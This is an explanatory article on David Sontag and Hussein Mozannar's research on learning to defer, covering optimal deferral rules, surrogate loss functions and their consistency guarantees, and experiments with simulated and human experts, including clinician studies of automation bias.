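# David Sontag's research on learning to defer and human-AI teams

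## Who should decide each case, the model or the person

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that divides decisions between a predictive model and a human expert. A hospital might let a model read the chest X-rays on which it makes few mistakes and send the others to a radiologist. The premise is that neither is better on every case, so a good division of the cases can outperform either alone. Related research leaves every decision with the person and studies when that person should use a model's advice.

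David Sontag, a machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has worked with Hussein Mozannar and other colleagues on training models to defer to people and on teaching people when to rely on models. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave a method for training a model that can hand a case over, and *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) returned to deferral. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) introduced a short course of practice cases on when to rely on a model. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated much of that course in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Mozannar's MIT thesis, *Training Human-AI Teams* (2024), which Sontag advised, covers both problems.

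Sontag joined the MIT faculty in 2017, after working at New York University, and has since worked largely on machine learning for health care. On *David Sontag's Home Page*, Sontag reports being on partial leave from MIT for 2025 and serving as chief executive of Layer Health, a company co-founded with former MIT students. It uses large language models to extract information from patient records. Pennic (2026) reported in November, in *Banner Health Invests in Layer Health and Adopts Enterprise Clinical Registries Solution*, that Banner Health, a nonprofit system with 33 hospitals, had invested in the company and was moving most of its clinical registry work onto Layer Health's product. Sources differ on Sontag's current MIT title. MIT CSAIL's *David Sontag*, a profile last updated in April 2026, lists "Visiting Professor", while a 2026 speaker biography from the World Medical Innovation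 Forum lists professor.

### Two ways to share the work

In deferral, the AI system determines whether a model or a human expert decides each case. The model, called the classifier, predicts the answer. A second function, the rejector, takes the same input and assigns the case to either the classifier or the expert, so only one of them answers. The expert may have information that the classifier lacks, for instance because privacy rules keep it out of the data. System error is the share of all cases that get a wrong answer, and coverage is the share that the classifier decides. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of content moderation at Facebook, where an algorithm filters out easily detected violations and human moderators screen the rest.

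In assisted decision-making, the person sees the model's advice, usually a suggested answer and perhaps an explanation, and always makes the decision. In the teaching paper, Mozannar and colleagues describe the person as also having a rejector, an internal sense of when the model is worth following, which they call the person's mental model of the AI. Engineers can train a deferral system's rejector directly on data, but they can only try to influence a radiologist's.

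In a hypothetical example, a radiology department has 1,000 chest X-rays to read. Half are standard films, and half are bedside films of patients too ill to stand.

| | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 standard films | 95% | 75% |
| 500 bedside films | 60% | 90% |
| All 1,000 films | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The model alone reads 475 standard films and 300 bedside films correctly, 775 in all. The radiologist alone reads 375 and 450 correctly, 825 in all. Splitting the films between them works better than giving them all to the radiologist, despite the radiologist's higher total. If the model reads the standard films and the radiologist reads the bedside films, together they get 475 + 450 = 925 right, or 92.5%. System error is then 7.5% and coverage is 50%.

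That ten-point gain over the radiologist depends on the rejector telling the two kinds of film apart. If it sends a random one in five films of each kind to the wrong party, accuracy drops to 87.5%. At two in five, accuracy falls to 82.5%, which the radiologist could achieve without the model.

### The optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag worked out what a perfect rejector would do. Take the label that is most probable given what the model can observe, and note the chance that this label is correct. Then take the chance that the expert is correct on cases with the same observed features. Defer when the expert's chance is at least as high. In symbols, with *x* for the observed features, *Y* for the true answer and *M* for the expert's answer:

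defer when P(*M* = *Y* | *x*) ≥ max over *y* of P(*Y* = *y* | *x*)

The system's chance of error on a case is that of whichever party answers it, the classifier or the expert. The choice on one case does not constrain the choice on another, so the system makes the fewest errors on average when the party less likely to be wrong answers each case. When the classifier answers, it should give its most probable label, as it would if there were no expert.

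The classifier should therefore defer when the expert is more likely to be right, not simply when its own confidence is low. If the classifier's best label on a film has a 50% chance of being right, and radiologists are right on such films 45% of the time, the classifier should keep the film. If it is 90% sure of its label but a radiologist would be right 97% of the time, it should defer. The rule can also account for the expert's time. If one reading by a radiologist is counted as a tenth of an error, the radiologist must be at least ten percentage points more accurate than the classifier to justify deferring. Curry (2020), in *MIT Researchers Develop AI System That Defers to a Human Collaborator*, quotes Sontag as saying that users can choose whether to optimise for accuracy or for the expert's time and effort.

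The expert's chance of being right is an average over information the rejector can't observe. A radiologist who has the patient's history may be nearly certain about one film and very unsure about another that looks the same to the model, but the rule has to treat both alike. The true probabilities are also unknown, so a system has to learn its rejector from past cases, each with the observed features, the correct answer and the expert's own answer. In the 2023 deferral paper, Mozannar and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays for which a panel of three or more radiologists supplies the correct answer and a single radiologist outside the panel supplies the expert's. Such data is expensive, which matters a good deal for the choice of training method.

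### From a fixed cost to a particular expert

In 1970, long before this work, Chow studied the trade-off between a classifier's error rate and how often it rejects a case, meaning that it declines to answer. In the usual form of Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and a fixed amount *c* for a rejection. The classifier should then answer only when its confidence exceeds 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two labels. With *c* at 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, "negative" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. The rule assumes exact probabilities, so a survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), warns against using it on confidence scores estimated from data.

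Chow's rule does not account for the expert's accuracy. Using a fixed rejection cost of 0.2 amounts to assuming that the expert is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. On the 1,000 films, this cost happens to give the ideal split, because the model's 95% accuracy is above the 80% threshold and its 60% accuracy on bedside films is below it. If the radiologist were right on only half of the bedside films, the rule would still reject all of them, and the department would end up with 475 + 250 = 725 correct readings, fewer than the model would get alone.

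Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) formalised this point in *Predict Responsibly* and proposed the name "learning to defer". They replaced the fixed penalty for rejection with the loss that the downstream decision-maker incurs on each case, and proved that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which that loss is constant. In their example, a model for detecting melanoma is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. An ordinary rejection rule would pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They extended the argument to fairness: if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

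In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) estimated the algorithm's error and the doctors' error on each case separately, then ranked the cases by the difference. They applied this method to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%, so comparing only the averages would have favoured full automation. Giving the algorithm only some of the images brought the error down to about 3.5%. Part of that gain came from extra doctors' opinions on the remaining images, which were included in the calculation because automating the easier images freed doctors' time.

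Mozannar and Sontag accept that comparing two separate confidence estimates gives the optimal rule if both are perfect. They object that the classifier learns its task without taking the expert into account. A small model, or one with little data, may then use its limited capacity on bedside films that the radiologist will read anyway, instead of improving on the standard ones. They wanted to train the classifier and the rejector together, which requires a loss function that scores their joint performance.

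### Why let the model decide, and why not

Sontag's group has argued both for AI that advises a person and for systems that assign each case to the person or the model, and the arguments are in tension. In the 2023 deferral paper, Mozannar and colleagues write, citing earlier studies, that people over-rely on AI advice when it is wrong, and that a person with AI advice rarely does better than the person or the model alone. They conclude that either the person or the model should decide each case. In the onboarding paper of the same year, Mozannar and colleagues conjecture that a person with AI advice is no more accurate than the better of the two. A deferral system can at least equal the better one, because its rejector can send every case there.

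The conjecture generalises from experiments and is not mathematically necessary. A radiologist who relied on the model for all the standard films and no others would reach the same 92.5% accuracy as a perfect rejector. But people often rely on the model in the wrong places. If the radiologist in the example adopted the model's answer on every film, accuracy would fall to 77.5%, five points below the radiologist's unaided accuracy.

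Mozannar and colleagues argue instead, in the teaching paper, that the person should make the final decision. Law and accountability may bar a machine from doing so where the stakes are high, they argue, and Sontag had already named trust and accountability as obstacles to full automation in clinics when talking to VentureBeat (2020). Mozannar and colleagues add that conditions at work may differ from those in the training data. For example, a surge of patients can change how accurate a tired doctor is. A person who makes the final decision can adapt to such changes and notice errors that nobody expected from the model. This approach is also practical because one model can serve every expert, and each newcomer learns to use it through onboarding, a training stage before the work begins.

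These papers focus on the accuracy of decisions, with some attention to fairness and people's time, and are not presented as alignment research. They still bear on human oversight, because each setting puts the human check in a different place. Under deferral, no radiologist looks at the 500 standard films, so the 25 that the model gets wrong go unnoticed. Suppose the hospital then buys a new scanner and the model's accuracy on standard films drops to 70%. A rejector trained on the old films may well keep assigning standard films to the model, and the radiologist, who sees only bedside films, would have no chance to notice the drop. Deferral removes the risk that a person will adopt a wrong suggestion, but it leaves some wrong answers unchecked. A hospital could have radiologists re-read a random sample of the model's cases, but it would have to add that safeguard itself.

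If the model only advises, the radiologist reads all 1,000 films and could notice the new scanner's effect within days. That is twice as many readings as the deferral system requires, and Mozannar and colleagues allow for a cap on the share of deferred cases because experts' time is short. The radiologist also has to form an independent view of each film. If they habitually accept the model's suggestions, the model is in effect making the decisions, which greatly weakens the argument that a person can catch unexpected errors. The case for keeping the person in charge therefore depends on whether people can learn where a model is weak, which the group's onboarding experiments were designed to test.

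## The theory of training a model to hand over decisions

System error is a count of mistakes. A tiny change to a network's weights usually changes no decisions, and therefore not the count, so gradient descent, the standard training method, has no slope to follow. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the count. Much of the theory of deferral concerns when a low surrogate loss guarantees a low system error.

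### Deferral as one more class

Mozannar and Sontag added "defer" to the list of labels, which turns the problem into something close to ordinary classification. With *K* labels, the network produces *K* + 1 scores, which the softmax function converts into positive outputs that sum to 1. The system gives the label with the highest output, or defers if the deferral output is highest. Adapting an existing network requires only one extra output unit and a new loss function.

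Let *p*(*y*) be the output for the true label and *p*(defer) the output for deferral. Let *e* be 1 if the expert answered the case correctly and 0 if not. The loss on that case is

L_CE = −log *p*(*y*) − *e* × log *p*(defer)

When the expert was wrong, the second term is zero and the loss reduces to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which is small when the output for the true label is close to 1. When the expert was right, deferring also counts as correct, so raising either the output for the true label or the output for deferral lowers the loss.

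Suppose that 100 chest X-rays look alike to the model. Seventy show healthy lungs, 30 show pneumonia, and the radiologist reads 80 of them correctly. The loss has 70 targets for "healthy", 30 for "pneumonia" and 80 for "defer". It is lowest when the model's outputs match the shares of these 180 targets, which are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. The output for "defer" is highest, so the system defers, which is correct because the radiologist is right 80% of the time and the best label, "healthy", only 70%. If the radiologist read only 60 correctly, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would answer "healthy" itself.

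In general, the best output for each label is its probability divided by 1 + P(*M* = *Y* | *x*), and the best deferral output is the expert's chance of being right divided by the same number. Dividing by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the highest output always agrees with the optimal deferral rule. Mozannar and Sontag proved that L_CE is consistent, meaning that minimising its expected value over all possible functions yields the classifier and rejector with the lowest system error. The loss is also convex in the scores. The result settled an open problem from 2019 of finding a consistent loss for rejection with more than two labels.

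A more general form of the loss includes other costs, such as the expert's time. It weights each possible action by the difference between the highest cost of any action on that case and the action's own cost. Mozannar and Sontag also introduced a parameter, α, that multiplies the first term of L_CE whenever the expert is right. Lowering α makes the classifier concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the loss is consistent only at α = 1.

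### Training the classifier and rejector together

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate their argument for joint training with an example in which the cases fall into two groups. The classifier and the rejector are both limited to being linear, meaning that each divides the cases with a single flat boundary.

In the smaller group, a flat boundary separates the two labels well. The larger group has two clusters, one that needs a complicated curved boundary and one where the features do not separate the labels at all. The expert classifies the whole larger group perfectly, partly by using information the model lacks. A classifier trained alone is fitted to reduce average error across both groups, and will probably end up with a boundary that suits neither. The best system would leave the larger group to the expert, fit the classifier to the smaller one, and use the rejector to tell the groups apart.

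*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022), which Sontag co-wrote, bounds how much higher the system's error can be when the classifier and rejector are trained separately rather than jointly. The bounds depend on the VC dimensions of the classifier's model class, *d*(*H*), and the rejector's, *d*(*R*). VC dimension measures a class's flexibility as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For problems with two labels, the gap in error in the worst case over data and experts is at least 1/(*d*(*H*) + 1). For the most favourable choice of classes with those dimensions, this worst-case gap is at most *d*(*R*)/*d*(*H*).

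If *d*(*H*) is 9, some combination of data and expert makes separate training ten percentage points worse. The guaranteed gap shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible. The upper bound is informative only if the classifier is much more flexible than the rejector. When the two have equal dimensions, the bound is 1, which any error rate satisfies. Both bounds assume that each method finds its best solution on the true distribution, so they don't account for the data needed to find it.

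Separate training can be the better choice when few expert answers are available. A hospital might have 100,000 films with confirmed diagnoses, of which a particular radiologist has read 2,000. Joint training, as Charusaie and colleagues analyse it, can use only the 2,000. Separate training can fit the classifier on the rest and needs the radiologist's answers only to train the rejector. When the class of models contains the best possible classifier, the larger set tightens their error bound for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag had earlier tried to work around the shortage of expert answers. Because L_CE depends only on whether the expert was right, they trained a second model to predict the expert's mistakes and used it to fill in the missing records.

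Charusaie and colleagues also proposed choosing which cases the expert should label. Their algorithm starts with many candidate rules for predicting the expert's mistakes. It asks the expert only about cases on which the surviving candidates disagree, and discards the candidates that turn out wrong. It then uses a surviving rule to train the classifier and rejector on cases the expert never saw. The number of expert answers needed to reach system error ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε), up to slower-growing factors. With randomly chosen cases, their bound grows like (1/ε²) log(1/ε).

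This saving depends on two strong assumptions. First, some classifier and rejector in the chosen classes must together make no errors. Second, some rule in the candidate set must predict every one of the expert's mistakes from the features alone. A radiologist who uses the patient's history or is sometimes tired would violate the second assumption.

### When the model class is limited

The consistency guarantee applies only when minimising over all possible functions. Linear models and small networks can represent only some of these functions, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them. This weakens the two-group argument, which was about limited models. In Mozannar and Sontag's simulation of two groups, L_CE matched separate training at α = 1 but outperformed it at α = 0, where L_CE is no longer consistent.

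In their 2023 deferral paper, Mozannar and colleagues trace the problem to the term −log *p*(*y*) in L_CE, which penalises the classifier for not fitting the label even when the system correctly defers the case. As the system becomes more confident in deferring, *p*(*y*) approaches zero and the penalty grows without limit.

The counterexample has three labels and four regions of cases. The expert is right only in the largest region, which holds 37.5% of the cases. That region has the same true label as the smallest, which holds 12.5%. Each of the model's outputs can respond to only one region, so a perfect system would defer in the largest region and use the shared label's output in the smallest. But L_CE is lower when that output responds to the largest region, where deferring already gives the right answer. The model then has no output to identify the smallest region.

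A loss that avoids this failure is called realizable consistent. If some classifier and rejector in the limited class make no errors together, minimising the loss within that class finds such a pair. Mozannar and Sontag defined this property for deferral in 2020, and Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that L_CE lacks it.

Finding a classifier and rejector that together make no errors can be extremely hard, whatever the loss. Mozannar and colleagues proved this for tasks with two labels where some pair of a linear classifier and a linear rejector is guaranteed to make no errors. For any fixed ε above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear pair with system error of at most 1/2 − ε, unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem in the class NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Coin flips would achieve an error of 1/2. Without deferral, linear programming efficiently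 finds a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists.

The proof builds on the problem of learning a rule that labels a case positive only if it satisfies two linear conditions. Khot and Saket showed in 2011 that learning such a rule is hard, even if the learner only has to do slightly better than chance. The proof uses an expert who always answers "negative". The rejector defers whenever a case fails the first condition, and the classifier checks the second condition on the remaining cases. The expert's answer is correct on every deferred case because that case has failed a condition, and the classifier labels the others correctly. The deferral system therefore computes exactly the two-condition rule, so an efficient method for training linear deferral systems would also solve the problem that Khot and Saket proved hard.

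The theorem describes the worst case, so some methods may still work on moderate amounts of data. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the linear problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and every constraint is linear. For each training case *i*, the variable *r* records whether the system defers, and *t* records whether the classifier is wrong. The classifier contributes an error only when *t* = 1 and *r* = 0. Writing this as (1 − *r*) × *t* would multiply two variables, which a linear program does not allow, so they replaced the product with a new variable φ that must be at least *t* − *r* and at least zero. Minimising the total error makes φ equal 1 when the classifier answers wrongly and 0 otherwise.

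Further constraints tie *r* and *t* to the two flat boundaries, assuming no training case lies too close to either. With *n* cases and *d* features, the program has 2*n* yes-or-no variables and *n* + 2*d* continuous ones. A solver that runs to completion finds the lowest possible training error. Capping the share of deferred cases, or requiring equal error rates across two groups of patients, takes only one more linear constraint. The drawback is that running time rises with the size of the training set.

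### A loss with both guarantees

For larger datasets and non-linear models, Mozannar and colleagues designed another surrogate loss:

L_RS = −2 log( *p*(*y*) + *e* × *p*(defer) )

When the expert is wrong, L_RS is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. When the expert is right, L_RS adds the outputs for the true label and deferral before taking the logarithm, so it makes no difference how the network divides probability between them. Suppose the expert is right and the network gives 0.05 to the true label and 0.9 to deferral. Deferring is a good decision here, but L_CE is about 3.1 with natural logarithms, nearly all of it from the label term, while L_RS is about 0.1. L_CE is lowest in such a case, at about 1.4, when the network gives 0.5 to each option.

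L_RS is realizable-consistent for any class in which multiplying all of a member's scores by a constant gives another member, which covers linear models and many neural networks. The proof takes a perfect pair and multiplies its scores by ever larger numbers. As the scores grow, the combined output for correct actions approaches 1 on every case, so the loss approaches zero. With base-2 logarithms, L_RS is never smaller than the system's error on a case, so a pair that minimises it must also have zero system error.

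L_RS is not jointly convex in the scores, so gradient descent may stop short of the minimum. A convex loss with the same guarantee would contradict the hardness theorem. The classifier may also be poor on the cases it learns to defer, in which case a hospital could not fall back on it when the radiologist is away. Mozannar and colleagues offer a version that mixes in ordinary cross-entropy on every case, but that version is not realizable-consistent.

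In 2023 they could not determine whether L_RS was also consistent in the original sense, and they left open whether any loss had both properties. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, settled the question: L_RS has both when the cost of deferral is simply the expert's error. They derived a family of losses of the form

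*c* × Ψ(*p*(*y*)) + (1 − *c*) × Ψ(*p*(*y*) + *p*(defer))

where *c* is the cost of deferring the case, between 0 and 1, and Ψ is a function that never increases. Choosing Ψ(*t*) = −log *t*, with *c* equal to 1 when the expert errs and 0 otherwise, gives L_RS apart from the factor of 2. Their proof of consistency for that choice does not extend to general costs, such as a charge for the radiologist's time. With Ψ(*t*) = 1 − *t*, both properties hold for any cost in the range.

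These guarantees still don't cover most real systems, because their models are limited and no pair in the class is perfect. Mao, Mohri and Zhong also prove error bounds for limited classes, but these contain an extra term that may not be zero.

### Reading the deferral output as a probability

A hospital may want to know how likely the radiologist is to be right, for example to decide which films to spend limited reading time on. The estimate is useful only if it is calibrated. Among cases where the system estimates a 70% chance that the radiologist is right, the radiologist should be right about 70% of the time.

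At the optimum, the deferral output *p* from L_CE equals the expert's accuracy divided by one plus that accuracy, so the implied accuracy is *p*/(1 − *p*). In the example with 100 similar films, an output of 0.44 correctly implies 80%. The optimal output never exceeds one half, but softmax allows any value up to 1, and an output of 0.6 implies an accuracy of 150%. Verma and Nalisnick trained a network with a simulated expert and found implied accuracies above 100% on 39.4% of test images. Rounding these down to 100% left the estimates overconfident. They do not dispute that L_CE is consistent, and a system with an impossible estimate may still defer correctly.

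Their alternative trains *K* + 1 separate yes-or-no outputs, each with its own probability *q* between 0 and 1. With the logistic version of their one-vs-all loss, a single case costs

−log *q*(*y*) − Σ log(1 − *q*(*k*)) − *e* × log *q*(defer) − (1 − *e*) × log(1 − *q*(defer))

where the sum runs over the wrong labels *k*. The last two terms train *q*(defer) directly as the probability that the expert is right. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is consistent too. What it gives up is a proper set of label probabilities, since the separate outputs need not sum to 1. It also lacks realizable consistency, as Mozannar and colleagues later showed.

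In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) traced the fault to symmetry rather than softmax. The underlying loss is symmetric in that it treats deferral as interchangeable with the labels. But label probabilities must sum to 1, while the expert's accuracy is a separate number between 0 and 1. They proved that building a deferral loss from any symmetric, consistent classification loss in the same way as L_CE gives estimates that are either unbounded or merely patch the impossible values.

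Their asymmetric version applies softmax to the labels alone. To estimate the expert's accuracy, it divides the exponential of the deferral score by the sum of all the exponentials except the largest label exponential. If the exponentials are 0.7 and 0.3 for the labels and 1.2 for deferral, the label probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert's estimated accuracy is 1.2/(0.3 + 1.2) = 0.8. This estimate can never exceed 1, and it is larger than the top label's probability exactly when the deferral score is the highest. The resulting loss is consistent and recovers the true probabilities at its minimum. They thus accept that L_CE is flawed but show that a corrected loss can still use softmax.

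### Several experts

When several experts are available, the best rule compares the probability of the most likely label with the accuracy of the expert most likely to be right on the case. The obvious extension of L_CE adds a target for every expert who was right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) that this distorts training. If six of eight experts are right on a case, it has seven targets and seven times the weight it would have in ordinary cross-entropy. Training then concentrates on easy cases where the experts agree.

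Redundant experts also bring the outputs closer together. With five identical radiologists in the earlier example, the targets total 500 instead of 180, and the outputs fall to 0.14 and 0.06 for the labels and 0.16 for each radiologist. Deferral still has the highest output, but by a much smaller margin.

Recent repairs have their own problems, according to the same paper. A 2026 loss from Liu and colleagues rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. It lowers the scores of the others, which can shut out a specialist who is rarely needed. A 2025 loss from Mao and colleagues rewards the total output on all correct actions, but gives no direct signal about which correct expert is better. Montreuil and colleagues instead use a softmax for the labels and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert. Their error bound does not worsen as experts are added, as long as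 each expert's weight in the loss stays fixed. But the label part of the loss ignores who will decide a case, so in the two-group example a linear classifier would again try to fit both groups.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system also choose what extra information to get for the expert, such as a retrieved document. Multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information can make the system pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But with exponential losses, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of their two penalties, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The system picks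 the second expert because the first one's score includes the high penalty for an option the system would never have used.

Models trained with any of these losses learn from the recorded answers of particular experts, and the losses' guarantees assume that those experts perform the same way after training. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a system that moves to a new hospital and has to learn each new radiologist's strengths and weaknesses from fresh answers.

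## Tests of deferral on simulated and recorded experts

Scoring a deferral system requires the expert's answer on every test case, including those the classifier would keep. Mozannar and Sontag used a simple program as the expert in most of their 2020 experiments and existing human labels in one, so no person received a deferred case. Their main baseline was the confidence method of Raghu and colleagues, which compares separate estimates of the classifier's and the expert's accuracy.

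### Simulated experts

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and horses. The simulated expert was perfect on the first *k* classes and guessed at random on the rest, so with *k* = 5 it would score 55% alone. The classifier alone scored 90.5%. With all 50,000 training images and *k* = 5, a system trained with L_CE reached 93.4% and the confidence method 92.5%.

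The gap was much wider with only 2,000 training images, where the L_CE system scored 70.1% and the confidence method 62.3%. The L_CE system classified 36% of the test images itself and got 72% of those right. The confidence method classified 73% itself and got 59% right, so it relied on a weak classifier far too often. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the difference partly to training one network instead of two, which takes less data. They also deliberately used a weaker classifier than they could have built. A larger, carefully tuned network can reach 96.2% on this task, which leaves an expert less to add.

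A mixture-of-experts loss, adapted from Madras and colleagues, failed on the same task. It weights the classifier's loss and the expert's loss by the probability that each will answer. As the network memorised the training images, its loss fell to zero while the expert's stayed the same, so the rejector learned never to defer. When *k* was 8 or 9, the system deferred usefully halfway through training but had stopped by the end. The original loss needs the expert's probabilities, but the simulated expert gave only answers. Mozannar and Sontag therefore assumed values for the probabilities, which may partly explain the failure.

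The chest X-ray experiment used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 X-rays from 65,240 patients. The experiment's "radiologist" was also a program. In the main version, it was always right on X-rays that showed support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, and right 70% of the time on the others. It was designed this way because a radiologist may know the medical history of a patient with a device. The 8% gain on enlarged hearts that news coverage reported in 2020 therefore came from pairing a classifier with a program, and is not evidence about radiologists.

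Mozannar and Sontag measured performance by AU-ROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For enlarged hearts, the L_CE system's best score was about 0.04 higher than the confidence method's, and its lead on the other four conditions was smaller. The simulated expert suited the L_CE system because the expert's accuracy depended on something visible in the film. When the expert was right 70% of the time regardless of the film, the lead shrank to 0.01 or less.

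### Recorded labels

CIFAR-10H adds about fifty people's labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag drew from these labels to simulate an average annotator, who was 95.2% accurate. They used half of the test images to learn where this simulated expert made mistakes, predicted its mistakes on the 50,000 training images, and tested on the other half of the test images.

The system reached 96.3% accuracy with a coverage of 52%, meaning that the classifier labelled 52% of the images and deferred the rest to the expert. The classifier was right on 99.2% of the images it kept, and the expert was right on 93.2% of the deferred ones. The expert scored two points lower than usual because the deferred images were harder. Compared with using the expert for every image, the system was about one point more accurate and roughly halved the expert's labelling. The confidence method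 reached 95.1%, slightly less than the expert alone.

### A fair expert in an unfair system

Another experiment used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. A language model identified which tweets were in African-American English. Mozannar and Sontag then measured the share of harmless tweets that a system wrongly flagged in each dialect group, and calculated the difference between the two shares.

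The first simulated expert was equally reliable on both groups and had a gap of only 0.03, compared with 0.226 for the classifier. When the confidence method combined them, the gap rose to 0.449, about twice the classifier's. The expert could correct only the tweets that the rejector passed on. Accuracy also rose, to 93.2%, from 88.3% for the classifier and 89.8% for the expert, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

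Training with L_CE did not reliably solve the problem. Its gap with the same expert was 0.294, lower than the confidence method's but above the classifier's. With an expert who was worse on tweets outside African-American English, L_CE had the larger gap, 0.231 against 0.15. Mozannar and Sontag conclude that their method did not discriminate significantly less, though they argue that joint training makes it easier to add a fairness constraint.

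### The 2023 benchmark

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues compared their integer program and L_RS with six earlier methods. They first generated data for which some linear classifier and rejector, used together, make no errors. The integer program and L_RS came close to zero error, as the theory predicts, while L_CE reached only 89% accuracy.

They then added noise, so that no pair could be perfect. On the classifier's side of the boundary, they replaced one label in ten with a coin flip. The expert erred on 10% of the cases it should receive and on 40% of the others. With 1,000 cases, the lowest achievable test error was 7.5%. The integer program's error was 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for L_RS and 21.4% for L_CE, the best earlier method. L_RS still beat the earlier methods where its guarantee did not apply, but its error was more than double the optimum.

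The results on real data were much closer. The experts were people, including radiologists, whose answers had been recorded. The table gives the accuracy of four methods on six of the nine real tasks. The last column shows the simplest approach, which defers when the classifier's confidence is low and ignores the expert's ability.

| Task | L_RS | L_CE | Confidence method | Classifier's confidence only |
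|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 96.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Predicting reoffending | 67.0% | 66.8% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Very noisy photographs | 75.5% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

Across the nine tasks, L_RS had the highest accuracy on three and the simplest approach on four, usually by less than a percentage point. A likely reason is that when a person is about equally accurate on every case, the rejector has little to learn beyond where the classifier is weak. These tests also used the version of L_RS with cross-entropy mixed in, which lacks the theoretical guarantee. Mozannar and colleagues advise trying the confidence method first. They recommend the integer program for small datasets where linear models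 are suitable, and L_RS especially when the model's capacity is limited.

### How people act on deferred cases

All of these scores depend on the assumption that people would give the same answers if a system handed them only selected cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Their system deferred 1% of images. Each participant judged 80 of these, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half.

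Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message about the AI and 61.9% of the time when a message said that the AI had deferred. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral message as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder. They doubt that the same pattern would hold for other tasks or for people with other levels of expertise.

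Clinicians reacted differently in a study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The 259 participants, from nine US states, chose treatments for written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. After three cases without AI, one randomly chosen group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model **defers** to you" instead. The results below cover only the decisions for which the system would hide its prediction.

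| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. A simulation based on the clinicians' unaided answers would have predicted 31% missed treatments, but the actual figure was 42%. The difference in overall accuracy between deferral and no AI was not statistically significant. Clinicians had to acknowledge beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient, yet some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent. They could also see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have distracted them from the hidden one. In Bondi's study, each image had only one question, so there were no other predictions to see.

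Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups, which also differed in age and profession. The study is also limited as evidence about a working deferral system. It was an online survey, and everyone did the cases without AI first. The system used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a real rejector would have to guess which ones were wrong.

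### Expert labels and staff time

Joint training also creates work for the organisation that uses it, because it needs a human answer for every training case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts may review only the most difficult 5% of purchases. For joint training, they would have to review many purchases that they would normally never see.

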